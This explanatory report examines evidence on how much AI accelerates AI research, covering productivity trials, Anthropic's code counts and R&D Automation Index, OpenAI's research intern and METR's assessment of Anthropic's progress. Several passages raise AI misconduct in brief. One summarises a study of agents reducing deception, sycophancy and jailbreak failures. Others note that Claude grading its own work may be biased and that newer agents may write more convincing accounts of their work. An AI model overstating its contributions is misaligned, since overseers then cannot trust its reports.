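A test from political science separates the choice of question from the design of the study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models to propose studies of American politics. Graders compared the proposals blind with condensed versions of papers by Jim Snyder, a leading figure in the field, and judged which study would answer its question more convincingly and which would teach more about something important.

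GPT-4's study designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 have won more than half of these comparisons. However, the graders mostly found the models' questions less valuable than Snyder's. As in TASTE, this result depends on an unreliable standard, because the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were good. Hall and Myers wonder whether the quality of a political science question is well defined enough for AI to aim at.

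AI research may offer a firmer standard, since a good direction eventually produces better models. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025, collected more than 90,000 research proposals from them, and compared these with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' broad directions but were much further from their concrete approaches. This test measures how well models anticipate other researchers, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score poorly.

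In tests published in November 2026, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is work its own staff do. Newsroom America reports that METR's employees did not consider any of the results useful. This fits the earlier experiment in which an agent working alone built a benchmark that was far too easy. METR also had models score philosophical arguments, and the models did worse than people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet, based on early evidence from Epoch AI's InnovationEval.

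### Anthropic's experiments

Choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, because the goal and earlier results narrow the options. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with the one a researcher had made. Claude's choice matched or beat the researcher's in 51% of cases at first, and in 64% later. These figures include ties, so at first Claude chose better in at most 51% of cases and the researcher in 49%. In the later comparison the researcher chose better in 36% of cases, so Claude chose better more often than the researcher if fewer than 28% of the cases were ties.

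Anthropic has also let AI agents run alignment projects from start to finish. The agents' result in the small experiment that Clark described did not carry over to a production model. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) was a larger study and had more success. Its agents worked on ten kinds of failure that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). They proposed training methods and data, and had to improve several safety scores at once without much harm to the model's general abilities.

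The agents' best methods substantially reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer test conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large as the one the agents had trained. Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Starting the agents with human ideas didn't help. Eight hours is very little time to develop a training method, so the same researchers might have won with a month. Even so, the comparison tested the agents' ideas as well as their code.

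This study and TASTE both came from Anthropic in August 2026 and concern AI safety research. In this study, agents did better than experienced researchers when benchmarks could score each attempt, but in TASTE, models could barely predict which untested proposals such researchers would prefer. Similarly, Opus 5.0 roughly matched the best expert on four TasteVal tasks with visible scores but was near chance on TASTE. The tests differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that AI's research judgement is strong when feedback is quick and clear, and much weaker when feedback is slow or a matter of opinion.

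*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) recommends handing AI the "number-go-up" tasks in safety research, those with a numerical result that anyone can check. People would still decide which numbers are worth raising and investigate surprising results. Some questions are hard to put in this form, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. In capabilities research, more goals already have a numerical measure, so an AI company could hand a large share of its experiments to AI before any model is good at choosing what to study.

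## Controlled trials of programmers working with AI

People still direct most of the research at AI companies, so its pace depends partly on labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers or engineers work with AI than without it. Asking them for an estimate is easy, but they never see how long the same task takes both with and without AI. Comparing tasks done with AI to tasks done without it can also mislead, because people choose AI for the tasks it suits. For example, a programmer might use AI for simple tasks that take an hour and do hard ones by hand in four. AI would then seem to make the programmer four times as fast, even if the simple tasks would have taken an hour without it.

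In a randomised controlled trial, programmers are randomly assigned to work with or without AI, or their tasks are. With enough programmers or tasks, the two groups have about the same average skill or difficulty, so any large difference in speed probably comes from the AI.

### The Copilot trials

The first trials tested tools that suggest the next lines of code as a programmer types. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2022 trial with 95 freelance programmers, 45 of whom were randomly chosen to get GitHub Copilot. Everyone had to write a toy web server, which reads a request for a page and returns the right response. A program counted as finished once it passed 12 automatic tests, and the pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

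Thirty-five people in each group finished. They took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a saving of 55.8% (95% confidence interval 21% to 89%). The effect is large, but the trial used a single small, fully specified task. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub and another for its owner, Microsoft.

Microsoft, Accenture and a third large firm ran field experiments on ordinary work, each giving a similar assistant to a random subset of its developers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined the results for 4,867 developers and found that the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points (a 95% interval of about 6% to 46%). An earlier preview of the first two experiments, *The Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, gave increases of 13% to 22% at Microsoft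 and 8% to 9% at Accenture, depending on the statistical method. It also warned of low compliance at Microsoft. If many developers ignore the tool they are given, the two groups work in much the same way, which makes it hard to measure the tool's effect on those who use it.

### METR's 2025 trial

METR's first trial had a very different result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) wanted to avoid two weaknesses of the earlier work. One was the use of a toy web server as the task, which is unlike most software development and probably resembles a lot of the code that models train on. The other was the use of completed tasks as a measure of productivity. Developers can complete more tasks without being more productive, by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

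METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict standards. Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. After the forecasts, a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed on each task. When it was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They reported their own working time, including time spent on revisions that reviewers requested, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

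The effect of AI was:

*S* = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative *S* means that AI saved time. Over 246 tasks, *S* came out at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers were slower when they could use AI. (The raw difference was 34%, but by chance the tasks with AI were slightly harder, and Becker and colleagues used the developers' forecasts to correct for this.)

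Almost everyone had expected the opposite:

| Who estimated the effect | Change in time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, forecasting | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts, forecasting | −38% |
| The developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The developers, after the study | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers' last estimate is the most troubling because they made it after doing the work. If a task takes 100 minutes by hand and 119 with AI, a developer who believes AI saved 20% of the time must think the task would have taken 149 minutes by hand, which is about 50% too high. Yet the same developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, so their mistake was specifically about AI.

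Programmers can also underestimate the speed-up from AI. In the Copilot trial, both groups estimated the gain at 35% on average, well below the measured 55.8%. So self-reported speed-ups can't be corrected by applying a standard discount.

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible on screen. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, which suggests that AI gave little help to people who already knew what to do. The sample was too small to establish how much each cause contributed to the slowdown.

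Becker and colleagues warned against generalising their result to unfamiliar code or new, small projects, where AI might have helped a great deal. A later reanalysis, *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, estimated that if results varied as much between trials as they do in medicine and economics, a new trial with equally capable AI could find anything from a 55% decrease to a 193% increase in time taken. The trial is therefore much better evidence that people misjudge their own speed than that AI generally slowed programmers down in early 2025. It is also too old to be direct evidence about current models.

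### Why the follow-up broke down

METR began a second trial in August 2025, when agents such as Claude Code and Codex were coming into wide use. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. By February 2026, METR no longer considered the data a reliable signal (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*).

The estimates moved towards a speed-up. METR found that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

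But many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and some refused to take part. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back tasks that they didn't want to do by hand. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it, because being randomly assigned to do them without AI would be too painful. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

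Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI would save 10% of the time on seven of them and 80% on the other three. Across all ten, AI would save 31% of the time. If the developer submits only the first seven, even a perfectly run trial will measure a saving of only 10%, because it randomizes only the tasks submitted.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks on which AI was forbidden, and one finished none of them. METR thinks the real speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, but calls the data "only very weak evidence" of how much larger. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up in the data at 6%. The estimate rose to 20% with values deliberately chosen to favour AI, as a test of how much selection might matter. Even 20% would be modest,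 although no reanalysis can supply data on the developers who chose not to take part.

### A fixed task for researchers

One way around the problem is to give everyone the same task. The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests timing people who use the newest AI on tasks for which the time needed without AI is known or estimated. Using 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost roughly $10,000 per new model. Nobody would have to work without AI, but any error in the estimated times would carry over into the result.

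METR tried another version in late 2026, comparing two models with each other. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

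This figure is the gain from using Fable 5 instead of Opus 4.6, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people 1.5 times as fast at this task, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast. The task is real AI engineering, but it has a score that anyone can measure, and AI does best on tasks like that. As with TasteVal's compute multiplier, a slightly better final result can look like a large saving in time when progress slows over the eight hours.

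An accidental experiment points the other way. A US export-control order cut off access to Fable 5 on 12 June 2026, and for two and a half weeks developers using Claude Code had to use older models, mostly Opus 4.8. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a paper by Yining Hua of Harvard, reports that the amount of work they merged barely changed, and that adopting a coding agent had made far more difference than moving to a better one.

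Both results could be right. Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6, so these developers probably lost less than the gap METR measured. Merging also depends on other people. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found that agents raised coding productivity across 718 firms, but that only part of the gain reached the firms' software output, because code review took longer and more changes needed revision. A researcher running a private experiment may not need anyone's approval before using the code, so this bottleneck may matter less in AI research than in commercial software.

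### Time saved and work done

With trials becoming harder to run, METR's Amy Deng looked for a cheaper measure in the records that coding agents leave behind. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of METR's technical staff produced in January 2026. For each person and day, Deng calculated:

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

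Deng calculated each person's factor by dividing the estimated time an experienced engineer would have needed by the time the person spent. A language model estimated the engineer's time from a summary of each transcript, counting only the successful parts of the work. Deng measured the person's time by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. The factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people.

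Deng regards these figures as soft upper limits on the staff's productivity gains. The language model's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of human ones, and mostly too high. People also use agents for tasks where they expect agents to help, so the transcripts leave out the rest of their work. Several of the staff estimated their own speed-up on the same work, and all of their estimates were below Deng's central figure.

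A deeper difficulty is that cheap coding changes what people choose to do. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes three quantities, which it expects to come in this order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Old tasks are what people did in a day before they had AI, and new tasks are what they do in a day now. Deng gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with an agent, at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, that day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours, so uplift on new tasks is 2.5. If the researcher's day before AI was also half coding and half meetings, the same work would now take 1 + 4 = 5 hours instead of eight, so uplift on old tasks is 1.6. The gain in value lies somewhere between the two.

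The gain in value may be close to the lower figure if people use AI for work that is barely worth doing. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) calls extreme cases "Cadillac tasks", where uplift on new tasks greatly exceeds the gain in value. In a sample of one METR employee's work, tasks they would have skipped without AI made up about 47% of the estimated time. Developers chose the tasks in METR's two large trials, so the results fall somewhere between uplift on old tasks and uplift on new ones, and the mix of tasks shifts as people adapt to AI.

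Agents working in parallel cause a different problem. Suppose a programmer takes two hours to do a task by hand, but can give three such tasks to three agents and have them all finished in three hours. A trial that times each task from start to finish would report a 50% slowdown, although the programmer has done six hours' work in three. Some developers in METR's second trial struggled to report their hours because they used agents in parallel. The person with the highest time savings factor in Deng's study averaged at least 2.3 main agents running at once, while nobody else averaged more than about 1.5. Deng couldn't tell whether running more agents caused the higher factor, or whether the extra work was worth much.

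Epoch AI applied Deng's method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor merged work estimated to take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI must have made these contributors much faster on those days, unless the estimates are badly wrong or the work was done over several days.

Timing a task also doesn't measure what people learn from doing it. Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports a randomised trial of 52 developers in which those who used AI understood the material less well, except when they asked it for explanations instead of delegating the work. Engineers who delegate may therefore save time now but find it harder to catch an agent's mistakes later.

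None of these trials covers researchers at a frontier company using its unreleased models. Those researchers may gain more than METR's volunteers because they have stronger models and can build their tools around them, or less if they spend most of their time waiting for experiments. Only the companies can run such a trial. Chan and colleagues propose trials of this kind, among other measures, but note that they take much more effort than surveying staff. A company would also have to persuade some of its researchers to work without AI, or with an older model, while their colleagues and competitors kept using the best one.

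## What AI companies report about their own work

AI companies have mostly published counts of code, staff surveys, and ratings of how much of the work AI does, rather than trials. Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic.

### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May. Before the company released Claude Code in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The amount of code each engineer merged stayed level from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

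Anthropic has since given higher figures in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), a brief from a Chinese financial news site, reports that Claude wrote over 90% of the code contributed in September. In the third quarter, Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

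Claude's true share may be higher. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and the lines not attributed to Claude include code generated by ordinary programs. If Claude's share was just over 90%, the other lines would come to more than four times everything an engineer contributed in 2024, and probably no one typed that much by hand.

The amount of code is a much worse guide to useful output. It grew more than fivefold between the second and third quarters. Even if Anthropic calculated the two figures somewhat differently, its engineers can hardly have become five times as useful in a few months. METR put the company's overall pace of progress in October at only about twice its historical rate. Anthropic called the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality. The company also says it doesn't reward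 staff for writing more lines, so they have no obvious reason to pad their code.

Even without padding, AI can inflate the line count by making it easy to write code that is barely worth having. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, guessed in an earlier post that engineers might be less than twice as productive even when AI writes 90% of the code. If an engineer contributes 45 times as much code as before, but each extra line is worth only 2% as much as an old one, the total value is 1 + 44 × 0.02 = 1.88 times what it was.

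One of Anthropic's examples shows how hard it is to judge the value of AI's work. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors to a thousandth of its previous level. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic says the work wouldn't have been done without AI, so the fixes were useful but probably not worth four years of an engineer's time.

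People also have to check what the agents produce. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, agents in interactive use were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Anthropic found that human code review had become a bottleneck, and a Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it can be merged. A retrospective test found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

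Still, Wilmers and colleagues followed the same employees over time and found that the employees' output rose as they adopted new AI tools, so hiring more productive people doesn't fully explain the extra code.

### What the staff say

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output with Claude Mythos Preview to what it would be without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question covered only the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway, so it measured something close to what METR calls uplift on old tasks.

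Such a question is hard to answer accurately, though. A researcher has to imagine doing months of recent work without AI, leave out the projects that exist only because of AI, and allow for time spent in meetings or waiting for experiments. Anthropic suspects that many respondents didn't think carefully about these complications, and expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an Anthropic risk report on earlier models, also warned that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. The developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time, but they took longer with it.

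Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* tests the figure by considering what would follow if it were true. Its author guesses that AI progress would double if researchers did their work about five times as fast, so a real fourfold gain would already have had a dramatic effect. Anthropic estimated that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. If Anthropic was right, even a fourfold gain could have produced only a modest speed-up.

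### The R&D Automation Index

In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a measure that doesn't depend on counting code or asking staff how productive they feel. Its R&D Automation Index tries to cover all the work of developing a model. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built it:

1. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its records for July 2026, including internal documents and messages on the chat service Slack.
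2. It sorted them into a tree of 542 categories, from broad kinds of work down to 378 narrow ones.
3. Claude investigated how staff and agents carry out these tasks and how much of the work AI does.
4. A separate Claude evaluator gave each a level of automation, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5.

The results for August 2026 were:

| Level | What AI does | Share of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Nothing, occasional help, or faster work on parts of a task that a person mostly does | Under 10% |
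| 3: collaborates | Large chunks, under close human direction | About two-thirds |
| 4: leads | Most of the task, from a general request, with a person supervising | 26% |
| 5: autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | None |

In February, Claude had led less than 1% of the work. The increase is large, but it partly reflects where the boundaries between levels fall. For example, if AI went from doing 70% of a typical task in February, with a person putting the pieces together, to 80% in August, with the person only correcting it, many tasks could move from level 3 to level 4 at about the same time. The index would then rise sharply even though AI's share of each task had grown only a little. How much human time each change of level frees matters more for the pace of research, and the index doesn't measure that.

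The choice of tasks also matters. By July 2026, Anthropic's staff had reorganised their work around Claude, so a sample from that month includes jobs they took on only because Claude could do them easily. Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective" and points out that forecasters would still need to know which tasks AI has to automate before progress speeds up sharply.

### Claude as the judge

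Claude can read far more records than a team of people could, and Anthropic can repeat the exercise regularly. But in the index, Claude rates its own contribution to the work of the company that trained it. A second copy of Claude may catch the first one's mistakes, but is likely to share its biases. AI graders tested on freelance projects for the Remote Labor Index overrated one model almost threefold.

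The records could mislead even an impartial judge. Agents leave a detailed log of everything they do, while a researcher who drops a bad idea over lunch may leave no record of that decision. The ratings could therefore give too much weight to the parts of a project that agents carried out and too little to the decisions behind them.

A constant bias, such as Claude always rating tasks half a level too high, wouldn't explain the rise since February, because it would have raised February's ratings too. The trend would be misleading if the bias changed, for instance because newer agents wrote more convincing accounts of their work. People could check for this by rating a random sample of tasks from both months without seeing Claude's ratings.

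Anthropic also uses Claude to judge whether its coding agent succeeds. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Claude rated a session a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing corrections. Claude may miss faults that an engineer would discover only weeks later.

In one case Anthropic did test its judge. Claude picked a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, but that comparison used only moments when the researcher had gone off course. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. So the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, and the 64% isn't evidence that Claude usually makes better decisions than Anthropic's researchers.

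Outsiders may soon be able to check more of this. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says the company plans to have outside evaluators from several organisations monitor measures like the index, and to give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's figures show a similar division of work. *Research acceleration* (2026), which announced the company's automated research intern on 6 September, defines an intern as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which would still work under human supervision.

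The Information's *Nvidia's New Hedge Against Chip Competitors?* reports that Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in July, before the announcement, that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks.

OpenAI's AI research intern often needs human help, however. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI looked at tasks its agents had successfully completed over the previous six months that would take a person four to eight hours. More than half had required at least one human intervention. The newest agents may need less help than this six-month figure suggests. The agents spent most of their effort on coding, evaluations, fixing infrastructure and monitoring experiments, and little on high-level planning.

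OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August than ever before, and that this went along with greater use of Codex. But the company's computing power also increased substantially over the same period. Researchers with more chips can run more experiments even with the same tools, so this figure doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI. OpenAI thinks agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but doesn't expect overall progress to grow as fast as these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

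### From faster code to faster training

A company can avoid many of these problems by measuring how AI affects the training of its models. Google DeepMind did this with AlphaEvolve, a coding system it announced in May 2025. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes.

Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix multiplication kernel used in training Gemini. AlphaEvolve made the kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Because AlphaEvolve itself runs on Gemini models, this is a small example of the feedback loop behind the short-timelines argument.

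The two percentages also illustrate Amdahl's law. A kernel that runs 23% faster saves about 19% of the time it used to take. If that saving is 1% of all training time, the kernel took up only about 5% of the total, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that 5%. Training efficiency has historically doubled every eight months, and at that rate a 1% saving equals three or four days of progress. An AI system would have to find many such improvements, or much bigger ones, to change the pace noticeably.

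Anthropic reports much larger speed-ups in its tests on small models. For each new release, it asks Claude to speed up the code that trains a small AI model without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. Engineers have already heavily optimised the code behind a frontier model, so it leaves much less to gain. The test is better evidence of how quickly Claude has overtaken people at this kind of work.

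Anthropic's experiment on supervising AI systems, which did not carry over to a production model, tested ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak model's performance and what the strong model could do if trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while Claude agents closed 97% using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing.

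### Investors and regulators

The companies have a strong interest in reporting impressive numbers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic published its June figures while preparing to go public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as presenting recursive self-improvement as the company's core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Evidence that Claude is already speeding up research makes that plan look more credible to investors and supports Anthropic's argument that the world needs a way to slow AI development. The Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in *RSI Is the New AGI*, saw both marketing and "a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account.

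Companies can also have reasons to play down the effect. A large measured speed-up could alarm regulators or trigger precautions under a company's own safety policy. A company that misstates facts in a securities filing also risks legal penalties, so the 90% and 45-fold figures are probably accurate for what Anthropic chose to count.

A company has the most freedom in choosing what to report. It can publish how much code its engineers merge but withhold the results that would show whether its models are improving faster. Toner and colleagues found that public evidence on automated AI research depended almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases of this kind.

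## METR's assessment of the speed-up at Anthropic

The best outside check on such figures is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving roughly twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason for the speed-up, but it could publish only part of its evidence.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

While preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview its staff (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About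 Twice as Fast* (2026). METR also lists metrics on different stages of training and forecasts for a future model, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

Anthropic could decline individual requests from METR. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR had not asked to. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

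METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR still depends on AI companies for access, and it acknowledges that it could lose that access by criticising redactions.

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and METR could say where Anthropic had done so and whether a conclusion depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public version is mainly an analysis of benchmark scores.

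### From scores to a rate of progress

Those scores come from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, thinks it probably draws on a larger set of internal benchmarks than Epoch AI's version does.

An index like this has to compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI explains the idea for a mathematics index that it built on a similar scale:

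chance that model *i* answers question *j* correctly = σ(*a*ⱼ × (θᵢ − *b*ⱼ))

Here θ is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. As in METR's time-horizon formula, σ turns any number into a probability. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, so a model gets more credit for solving questions that most others fail. Epoch AI then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

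METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before then

METR dated each model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, so that it could put unreleased and released models on the same timeline. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend as about 29 points a year. METR found that the recent trend was 1.9 times as fast as the earlier one, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year. In the year to October 2026, Anthropic therefore made about as much progress as it would have made in two years at the earlier rate.

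### How firm the figure is

The 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, this covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not METR's choice of models. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The benchmark scores alone therefore don't rule out that progress barely accelerated.

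The assumption about difficulty matters so much partly because the benchmarks are close to saturated. In Epoch AI's formula, with *a* set to 1, a model gains 0.1 units of ability by going from 50% to 52.5% on questions of equal difficulty, but 0.72 units by going from 95% to 97.5%, about seven times as much for the same number of extra correct answers. When the best models get nearly everything right, a few hard or faulty questions can determine how fast they appear to be improving.

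The ratio fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny reports that METR thought the gap might exist because its figures for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR also mentions overfitting to benchmarks as a possible bias, which would make the acceleration look too large.

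METR's overall judgement also drew on evidence it could not publish. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. If the new pace continued, ten years of progress at the old rate would take nearly eight years at the low end of this range and a little over three at the high end.

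### A jump or a steeper slope

A company's scores can rise quickly for a year without any lasting change in its pace of improvement. Suppose the old trend of 15 points a year continued, but one unusually good model added another 14. Scores would rise 29 points that year, as if the pace had nearly doubled, but only 15 points the next year.

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, could have been such a model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of its scores, suggests that Anthropic may have trained it with an unusually large amount of compute. If so, the jump might be temporary, and later models would return to a slower pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, although dprkay is unsure whether METR's statement covers the jump at Mythos Preview or only the steeper slope.

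Most of the unreleased models are newer than the public ones, so they help show whether there was a single jump. Mowshowitz thinks one could have argued for a single jump from the public models alone, but that the unreleased models rule it out. With the unreleased models included, the estimated acceleration is about 1.9, up from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document.

The data could still reflect both a one-time jump and a steeper trend. When dprkay had Claude redraw METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview, the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. Allowing ten weeks for researchers to start benefiting from the new model raised this to 1.69. These are quick refits of a few noisy points, but they suggest that part of the 1.9 may be a one-time gain. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has reached twofold only recently.

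### How much of it is due to AI

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but called the guess substantially uncertain. On a simple reading, this means 80% of the extra speed comes from AI. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI. If the true figure is only 1.3 times the old pace, AI adds about a quarter to the old pace.

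METR thinks factors other than AI probably played a large role in the speed-up in late 2025. This fits METR's controlled trials, which found little or no gain from the AI tools of 2025. It would be surprising if similar tools had almost doubled the pace of research at Anthropic by October. METR claims that AI gradually became the main cause during 2026, when the models were much stronger.

According to Brinsa, one researcher said in an interview that AI let people try far more ideas, including experiments they would once have skipped because each took a day or two of work. But EconoTimes reports that METR had no decisive evidence on AI's role, and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation unrelated to AI, which Anthropic redacted.

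In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff used emoji to vote on how much faster the company's best internal model made them at their own work. Their average estimate was about 12 times as fast. METR gave this little weight. Brinsa also notes that the estimate is not a measure of overall research progress, because a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for the training run, and the idea may still fail.

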